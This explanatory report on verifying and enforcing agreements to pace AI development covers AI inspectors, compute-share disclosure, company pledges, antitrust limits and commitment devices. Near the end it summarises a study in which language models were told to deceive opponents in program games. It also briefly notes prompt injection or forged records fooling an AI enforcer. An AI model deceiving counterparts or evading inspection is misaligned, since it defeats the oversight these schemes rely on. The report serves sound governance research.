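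A also needs to be sure that no data the inspector read remains afterward. Shumailov and colleagues note that enclaves on H100 and H200 chips can't guarantee this, so operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on. A and B could instead run the inspector on a disconnected computer in A's building, read its answer from the screen together, and let A destroy the computer. B would need to be sure the computer was running the agreed software. Forethought suggests studying whether two parties in the same room as a computer could establish exactly what code it is running.

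Erasing the inspector puts B at a disadvantage, because nobody can ask it to explain its answer. Duddu and He's prototype reduces this problem by signing a hash of the records that the inspecting model read. If B kept the hash, A would have to produce the same records for a second inspection, and a new inspector could repeat the check.

### False records

None of these safeguards will help if A gives the inspector false records. An enclave can prove which logs the inspector read, but not that they are true. A human inspector can ask to see another room or notice that a supposedly idle hall is hot. An AI inspector on a sealed machine sees only what A supplies, so if it asks for the missing 14 days of records, A can make them up.

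Forging a year of records used to take a lot of work because the job logs had to agree with the electricity bills, repair requests and staff messages. AI could make this much easier. Forethought acknowledges that it is substantially harder to check an institution that manipulates its own data, possibly with AI. It suggests building a system to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds. This would be a useful test, but an institution that got a copy of the detector could use it to improve its forgeries.

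Physical evidence helps most when A has to commit to it before knowing what the inspector will ask. If B received hashes of A's network traffic throughout the year, A couldn't later invent traffic for the missing 14 days. The warhead test and Liang and colleagues' protocol also make the host commit before the inspector chooses. A could still send false traffic while the recorder was running, but recomputation would test whether the declared model had produced it. MIRI would repeat the recomputation on several trusted systems of different kinds, so that one compromised machine couldn't get a false record accepted.

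Independent measurements would also let the inspector use the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. The inspector could then check whether the logs account for what every chip was doing, as well as whether they show a forbidden run. B would need its own count of the chips and its own evidence of how heavily they had been used.

People can contradict the records too. An engineer on duty during the missing 14 days might remember what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers by guaranteeing them asylum and providing reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They also suggest having AI systems that develop new algorithms keep logs of their work for a trusted verifier, since there may be fewer human witnesses as AI does more of the research. Forethought imagines that robot inspectors might one day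 visit A's offices and interview its employees.

An AI inspector would be most useful for comparing the inspected party's files with evidence that the party can't easily change. Traffic records, power readings and interviews could add up to far more material than a human team could read, and the party might object less to software reading it than to foreign officials doing so.

Forethought guesses that early uses will be much more modest. A company in a lawsuit could show that the documents it withheld were legally privileged, or a manufacturer could show that its materials came from ethical sources without naming its suppliers. Human auditors could later open a sample of the files to see how often the AI inspector had been wrong. Governments would need to know that error rate before relying on an AI inspector for a treaty, though inspecting honest companies would give it little practice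 at detecting deliberate forgery.

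## Agreements among AI companies

Unlike rival governments, two rival companies in the same country are subject to the same courts. If two developers sign a lawful contract to slow AI development, either can sue the other for breaking it. Regulators can demand records, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Engineers often move between AI companies and know what their old employer was doing. They also risk far less by reporting a breach than someone in a secret military programme would.

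Legal duties to report incidents still leave gaps. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. One reason may be that the scope of the duty is unclear. The United States may strengthen legal protection for staff who report wrongdoing. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points to signs of broad support for this in both parties.

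Companies also face obstacles that governments don't. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to, and foreign developers can stay outside any pact. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies agreed to slow down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the Americans would probably lose only part of their lead. This is one analyst's estimate, and it would be too optimistic if Chinese developers made more discoveries of their own.

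### What the companies pledged in 2026

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of AI companies called on governments to pace the development of frontier AI. The letter contains no company promise that anyone could check. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues replied that governments should prepare now but slow companies down only if automated AI research crosses a threshold that signals severe risk. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm.

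Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

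The first evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

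METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with those redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

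An evaluator who works inside a company is much harder to mislead than one who receives a finished report. But METR's six-person team can read only a small part of what a frontier company produces. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team is a pilot and that banks get far larger teams of examiners. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator. In June, two members of Congress released a draft bill under which a federal agency would license auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether the company followed them. Companies would still hire the auditors, but the government could withdraw an auditor's licence, which would give auditors a reason not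 to please their clients.

At first, METR had no commitment about the speed of development to verify. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to limit the pace of development and described steps Anthropic had already taken. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it for research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

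METR could check both steps from Anthropic's job records and internal plans. An outsider can't tell whether the training run would have started in November. The 14-day wait would need a clear definition, because engineers use models both to do research and to write ordinary code, some of which ends up in the next model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the September essay by promising to have evaluators with the same level of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, called them only "somewhat embedded".

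According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI also published its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to show its progress, and asked other companies to do the same. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. An evaluator could repeat the measurement on fresh text, so a perplexity figure is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same test text, and perplexity would miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning after its first stage of training.

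The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed it. On 3 December they met with officials and agreed on dates, which Reuters reported:

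| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announced how its controls will keep models out of systems they shouldn't access |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for its internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Had an independent board committee meet to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

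A company can prove that it met these deadlines by naming its auditor and publishing its standards. But it could meet them all while developing AI as fast as before, because the Accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. If one company's auditor is strict and another's is lenient, a comparison of their reports will favour the company with the lenient auditor.

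### Publishing how the chips are used

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes judging whether an AI company has slowed down by the share of its compute that it spends on making its models more capable. A company would slow down by moving chips from that research to other work, such as serving customers. This measure is more direct than an auditor's certificate or a board meeting, neither of which would show one company whether another had slowed down.

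Each company would first log every job on its chips. An entry would record the type of work, who started it, when it ran, which chips it used and for how long, and the code or model involved. For research, the entry would also list any AI agents or further jobs that the job had started, so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its origin. For inference, it would show whether the company later used the results for training. The log would also include transcripts, unless the company had promised a customer not to keep them.

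The company would then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. It would also have to convert different chips to a common unit, such as the Nvidia H100. Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s to serve customers and 25,000 newer chips for capabilities research. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research uses 56% of the company's compute. If each counts as 1.5, research uses 43%. The company could therefore appear to slow down by lowering the conversion ratio, without reassigning any chips, which is why Dean and Larsen want it to publish its ratios.

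Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, its methods and an estimated error rate. It would also describe around 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If mislabelled projects took up 10% of the non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they took up 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

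Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move it to a channel where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports. Directors who might be liable would have a strong reason to investigate their own company first.

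Before pacing, the company in Dean and Larsen's example divides its compute like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, with results later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows make up the 66% that goes to improving capabilities. With pacing, this falls to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%. If the company has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the number used for improving capabilities falls from 66,000 to 20,000. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, 20,000 H100s would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.3 × 10²⁶ for 66,000.

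A limit on the share of compute used for research would weaken as companies bought more chips. If this company doubled its compute every year, 20% of the total would exceed the original 66,000 after about 21 months. A lasting slowdown would need either an additional limit on the amount of research compute or a share limit that fell over time.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under commercial pressure would have strong incentives to evade it. They worry most that companies could misclassify research or do it on outside compute that never enters the log. Both could happen without anyone lying outright. For example, a manager with a fixed research budget could describe borderline projects in the most convenient way. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could hide work from the executives.

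Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a paced company from one that still uses 66%, but it would not rule out a secret project. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The estimate is untested, although the techniques described earlier for measuring workloads could help auditors check the log against the chips.

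Companies may resist the proposal because it exposes their plans. According to Clubic, Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. A total for capabilities research reveals less than a list of projects, but rivals could still infer from a sudden rise that a company was about to train a new model.

### Who decides what counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen define capabilities research as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Suppose A's researchers build a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning. The tool could help them notice deception, but A could also use it to train a model that reasons better, so the whole project counts as capabilities research.

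A broad definition makes it harder to relabel research, but it discourages some valuable safety work, because A's tool would have to compete with ordinary training for the same 20%. A narrower definition would exempt the tool but encourage A to describe other projects as safety research. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition. They say the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt compute to make models much more capable, but deciding whether that condition holds requires much the same judgement as drawing the line.

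Under one proposal, the company makes the first decision and an auditor checks it. If each company has its own auditor, the auditors will soon apply different standards. Companies could write shared rules, but the largest might exempt their own methods and restrict those of smaller competitors. A government could write the rules instead, but officials might use them to favour or punish particular companies.

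The AI Futures Project considered regulating risk directly. Unlike a limit on research compute, this would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if those algorithms were only a tenth as efficient. But the group thought a rule based on risk would be more vulnerable to bad or incompetent government, because risk assessments are so subjective. A limit on the share of compute used for research is cruder but leaves officials less discretion. Auditors could reduce the remaining discretion by publishing their decisions on difficult cases, with secrets removed, so that companies and outsiders could check whether the auditors treated similar projects alike.

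### When a safety pact becomes a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually so they can charge more. An agreed slowdown resembles a cartel in that both keep products off the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways AI companies could cooperate on safety and lists the competition problems they might cause: restrictions on output, price-fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing sensitive information. The last column of the table below applies that list to five of these forms of cooperation.

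| Cooperation | Safety benefit | Main competition problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds dangers that one company would miss | Rivals see unreleased products |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Stops companies repeating mistakes | Small, if reports cover only failures |
| Pooling compute for safety work | Lets smaller companies test models quickly | Rivals learn about capacity and costs |
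| Pausing when a model crosses a safety threshold | Gives time to investigate | Directly restricts output |
| Setting common standards | Raises the minimum | Could exclude newcomers or discourage anyone from exceeding the standard |

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing among competitors whatever the justification, and judge most other agreements by their effect on competition. Safety is not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A company that defended an agreement to pause AI development by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a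 similar argument.

EU law gives more weight to an agreement's benefits. It can allow an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate it. Joint research between competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is no more than 25%, but the exemption generally doesn't cover limits on output. The leading AI companies would probably exceed that share, so they would have to show that their agreement meets those four conditions.

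In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. This is close to what critics of a safety pact fear. If AI companies met regularly to set minimum safety standards, as they are expected to under the Accord, they could likewise settle on doing no more than the minimum.

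Coordination technology could make such collusion easier. A confidential mediator with access to each company's costs could recommend prices as easily as limits on training, without the companies ever having to speak to each other. The US Justice Department made a related complaint in 2024 when it sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. Forethought's design for introducing potential partners has the same problem, because hiding what people want from outsiders protects them from exploitation but also lets them collude.

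The restrictions in a pact are better evidence of whether it is a cartel than its stated purpose, because companies can give almost any agreement a respectable purpose. A limit on capabilities research leaves companies free to compete on price, and in Dean and Larsen's example the share of compute serving customers more than doubles. If prices rose while chips stood idle, regulators would have good reason to suspect a cartel. A clause about prices, customers or wages would be suspicious from the start. An agreement not to hire each other's staff would be even worse, because it would also remove one of the ways outsiders learn of a breach.

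Publishing the agreement's text and the companies' compute shares gives the public a chance to object, whereas exchanging the same figures privately helps only the companies. Details that rivals could use to match prices, such as the cost of serving each model, should go only to an auditor, whose staff would need to keep one company's secrets from another. METR already does something similar by keeping its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, but complete separation would prevent anyone from comparing two companies directly.

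An official with no stake in the companies should be able to attend their meetings and end the pact if it stops serving its purpose. An expiry date would also help, because the companies would have to justify renewing the pact. Even with these safeguards, the companies could collude in ways that competition law doesn't prohibit. American companies, for example, could lawfully agree to lobby together for weak regulation.

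### Whether companies can slow down without government

The podcast host Rodriguez (2026) argues that companies face the same dilemma as A and B, so a slowdown needs rules that bind them all at once. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Rodriguez expects competitive pressure to grow as AI does more of the research, because a company that pauses for a month could then fall several months behind.

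InfoCom reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If each of the Accord's six signatories had an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 53%. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better.", Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

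The reply is that laws may come too late. Amodei says companies should set standards voluntarily while legislation is under way, in a September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The delay could be long. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

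Amodei also believes that a careful company can lead others to be more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that a company that races in order to lead by example also encourages its rivals to race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

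The delays so far offer some support to both sides. OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer, and Anthropic has postponed its own by at least six weeks, so a company can slow down a little without a law or a pact. Neither company has shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position, and Rodriguez's argument applies to delays of that length.

Governments could also help without passing a new law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and Felstead reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what competition law allows. US agencies had published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them that year. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating. Lawyers now advise companies on how to reduce antitrust risk, for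 example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A and B could submit a narrow agreement with published compute shares, a common auditor and a fixed waiting period before they use a new model for research. A favourable answer would remove one large risk without a vote in Congress, but it would not protect them from private lawsuits or European regulators, or constrain a third company that refused to sign.

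## Enforcement and binding commitments

Suppose the checks work, and developer B learns that developer A is training a forbidden model. The risk of being caught deters A only if A expects to lose something as a result. B can respond on its own, or the two can agree in advance on a penalty that neither controls alone.

### Going back to the race

B's simplest response is to race too. Game theorists call it a grim trigger if each developer slows until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. With the numbers in the payoff table, this sustains the deal if δ, the weight A gives to the next round relative to the present one, is at least one third:

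δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

The numerator is A's gain from cheating for one round, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between racing alone and racing together. If racing alone is worth 10, the threshold rises to 7/9.

A has good reason to expect B to respond this way, because B gets 1 by racing against a racing rival and 0 by slowing. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a party to a punishment it may not want to carry out, and a warning, which describes what it would do anyway. Going back to the race is a warning, but never slowing down again is less believable, because both developers would gain by restoring the deal. If A expects B to forgive it after one round in which both race, δ has to be at least 1/2.

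The calculation also assumes that B can still catch up. Suppose that one round of racing alone gives A a chance q of winning the contest outright, after which it gets 4 in every later round. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ 1/(3(1 − q))

If q is one half, δ must be at least 2/3. If q is two thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough. If one round's lead decides everything, B can no longer punish A. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly finds, using a formal model, that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Faster detection lowers q by giving A less time to advance alone, but faster AI research raises it.

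### Penalties arranged in advance

If the prospect of another race isn't enough to deter cheating, A and B could set up a penalty for it in advance. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Device | Who can stop it | What a false alarm costs | Whether a state would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Any government that is supposed to impose them | Lost trade on both sides | States already live with the risk, but would resist making sanctions automatic |
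| Deposit held by a third party | The holder, or the government that controls the holder | The deposit, unless an appeal recovers it | Plausible for sums a treasury could afford to lose |
| Shared control of hardware | Either party, if the chips need both parties' permission to run | Idle chips until both agree to restart them | Possible for a joint site, very unlikely for military computing |
| Automatic shutdown | Nobody in time, unless the design includes a delay or an override | Sudden loss of every service that runs on the chips | Unlikely beyond a few agreed sites |
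| AI system that applies the treaty | Anyone who can change its model, instructions or power supply | Whatever penalty it controls, perhaps at many sites at once | Perhaps for small penalties that people can reverse |

**Sanctions** also hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries may decide not to act. The United States and China can each veto sanctions in the United Nations Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a veto could not stop UN sanctions from returning, because they would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that restoring sanctions automatically does not ensure that countries will apply them.

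**Deposits** avoid this problem because the money has already left A's hands. Suppose A loses a deposit F if inspectors catch it cheating, which happens with probability p, and also loses it to a false alarm with probability f if it is honest. If A keeps the gains from cheating even when it is caught, the deposit deters it when

F ≥ 1/(p − f)

If the chance of detecting a violation (p) is 50% and the chance of a false alarm (f) is 10%, a deposit of 2.5 is enough to deter cheating. If racing alone is worth 10, the deposit has to be 17.5. An honest party would then lose an average of 1.75 per round to false alarms, leaving it 1.25 from the deal, hardly more than the 1 it would get from a race. Deposits therefore work better when the gain from cheating is modest than when the parties are competing for global power.

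Hostile states have used deposits before. Under the 1981 Algiers Accords, $1 billion of Iran's money went into an account at a Dutch bank to pay successful American claims, and Iran had to top it up if it fell below $500 million. But since 2022 Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, which gives other states a reason not to leave large sums abroad. A forfeited deposit should also go to someone other than B, so that B can't profit from a false accusation.

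**Shared control** could mean chips that run only with a regularly renewed licence signed by both sides. B could stop a forbidden training run on A's chips by withholding its signature, but it could also withhold it during a dispute about tariffs. Giving A the same power over B's chips would discourage this, though each government would then depend on its rival to keep its data centres running. If a neutral body could also sign, and any two signatures were enough to renew a licence, neither government could shut down the other's chips alone.

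**Automatic shutdown** removes the delay in which B might hesitate or A might talk its way out. Kill switches appear in four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require operators to switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown reliable as a last resort, but they assessed only whether it would work technically and didn't consider objections about sovereignty.

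False alarms make it risky to connect a switch directly to a sensor such as Kimpson's. Requiring monitors to agree reduces this risk. Suppose three independent monitors each catch 80% of breaches and each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. A switch that acts when any two agree would catch about 90% of breaches and have a 0.7% chance of a false alarm in a year.

**An AI enforcer** would have more discretion than a switch. It could recognise, for example, that a sensor had failed. Unlike a government, it would also have no elections or trade talks to consider. Forethought suggests that AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions but does not give a design. One version could take an AI inspector's findings, decide whether they amount to a breach, choose a penalty from an agreed list, and send a signed order to the bank that holds the deposit or the server that issues chip licences.

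An AI enforcer would have all the weaknesses of an AI inspector, and a successful forgery or prompt injection would trigger a penalty as well as a false report. A reasonable first step would be an enforcer that can only delay a chip licence for a few days while officials from both sides review its reasons. This would make enforcement slower, but it would show how often the officials disagreed with the enforcer before anyone gave it more power.

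### Trading technology for restraint

A deal can also last because both parties keep benefiting from it. In the preliminary working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader in an AI race shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research.

In the model, two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI, and one of them, A, starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. At a point nobody knows in advance, one more discovery produces "transformative AI" and ends the race, with a lasting benefit for the winner and a lasting loss for the loser.

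Under the pact, B does no research. Whenever A makes a discovery, it gives B an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If A stops sharing or B starts researching, the pact ends and both go back to what they would have done without it, which is often to race. A can be certain that it will reach transformative AI first, while B gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only A is trying anything new.

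The pact can fail if the gap between A and B is too small or too large. If B is just behind, it has a good chance of overtaking A and would rather race. If B is very far behind, A has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. B would break it at a gap of one, and A would break it at a gap of three or more.

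They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, any large enough gap prevents a race, either because B gives up or because A shares technology to avoid the accidents B would cause. The effect appears when advances are valuable enough that B would keep researching however far behind it fell, and A would rather keep its discoveries than share them with a distant rival. If advances are worth even more, no gap prevents a race.

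The pact also requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm to the loser in their example from 4 per period to 1, the pact failed at every gap, because A no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

A could pay B in cash instead, but in some cases such a deal unravels. While B accepts money and does no research, A pulls further ahead, until B is too far behind to race effectively and A has no reason to keep paying. B can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. A can foresee that and would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first. Sharing technology avoids this because B never loses its ability to race. The pact therefore deals with one of Fearon's commitment problems, in which A's promise becomes worthless once A has grown stronger. Cash does work in some versions of the model, including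 some in which sharing technology doesn't.

The pact doesn't always require perfect verification. Stafford and Trager tried a version in which A couldn't see B's research unless it caused an accident. Some pacts collapsed, but others survived, for example when transformative AI was probably many periods away, so that secret research was expensive and unlikely to succeed soon.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts offered these countries little in return. Several that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The effect of that help is disputed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also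 found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

The pact has a serious drawback as a way to slow AI down, because A never has to stop. Removing the pressure of a close rival might make A more careful, but B has to agree to lose the race for transformative AI. Beijing would probably not accept that while it believes it can catch up. Washington is also moving away from such a bargain, having further restricted China's access to chips in November 2026.

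The parties would also need to decide which technology is safe to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risks of cooperation depend heavily on the area of research, partly because some work would advance dangerous capabilities. A method for securing a data centre is probably safer to share than a method for training models. An international body could manage the exchange, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency, though its first job would be to monitor and harmonise national rules.

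### Programs that read each other

All these arrangements need time, because the penalty or payment comes after the choice it is meant to influence. A conditional commitment is a binding policy whose action depends on what the other party does or has committed to. It can work even if A and B choose only once.

"I will slow down if you will" sounds like such a policy, but if both developers say it, each is waiting for the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way out of this circle. Each player submits a computer program that will choose its action, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose A and B both submit this one:

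*If the other program is identical to this one, slow down. Otherwise, race.*

The texts match, so both programs slow down and each developer gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets 1 at best. Neither developer can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The equilibrium holds in a single round, however little either developer cares about the future, because B's program already specifies how to respond to a change in A's.

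The same trick can support much worse deals. Suppose both developers submit a program that makes B slow down every time and A race with a 60% chance, but that races if the other program's text differs. A gets an average of 3.6 and B gets 1.2. B still has no reason to submit a different program, because A's program would then race and leave B with 1 at most. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in this table. Both developers racing also remains an equilibrium.

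*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves a similar result for conditional commitments in general. In any two-player game, simple voluntary commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that meets this minimum. The devices make a good deal possible, but A and B still have to agree on which deal to program, and the stronger party may insist on the 3.6.

A well-designed procedure might narrow the choice. Xiong (2018) reports in a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, that a commitment protocol can always reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. That would rule out mutual racing but not the deal that gives A 3.6 and B 1.2, which is also efficient.

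Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since one extra space in A's copy would make both sides race. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs whose choices depend on what the other program will do, not on its exact text. One of them races unless it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will slow down against it. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of this program both slow down, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem in logic by Martin Löb. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement itself. Here, a short enough proof that both programs slow down would cause them to slow down, so such a proof exists.

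Small differences between cautious programs can greatly change their payoffs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the suspicious program meets a trusting one that slows down unless it can prove the other will race. In their proof system, with equal limits on proof length, the suspicious program always races and the trusting one always slows down. Their payoffs are 4 and 0 respectively, even though neither program was designed to exploit the other. Similarly, two governments that both promise to follow the evidence could get very different results if one presumes guilt and the other presumes innocence.

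### What language models do with visible programs

Language models can now read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models read them. They gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' descriptive names hidden and 84% with every name scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

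Random errors at that rate would not ruin a deal. Suppose A submits a program that always races, and B's reader has a 12% chance of mistaking it for a cooperative one. A gets 4 with a 12% chance and 1 otherwise, or about 1.4 on average. Two honest developers who misread each other equally often would still average about 2.8. But A would look for a program that B's reader gets wrong, and most of the programs in the test were not written to fool a language model.

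The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, write programs against each other for ten rounds. Each copy could see its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies tried more tricks but didn't score much better than their opponents. The cooperative ones lost some points to the others, but not many.

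Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, entirely cooperative and entirely deceptive populations were both stable. In a harder game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. These results fit well with the theory, in which visible programs allow cooperation but don't guarantee it.

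These results are weaker evidence about binding commitments than they seem. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, as the models came to rely on how their opponents had played before. The models could also rewrite their programs after every round. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which can sustain cooperation even when players can't see each other's code.

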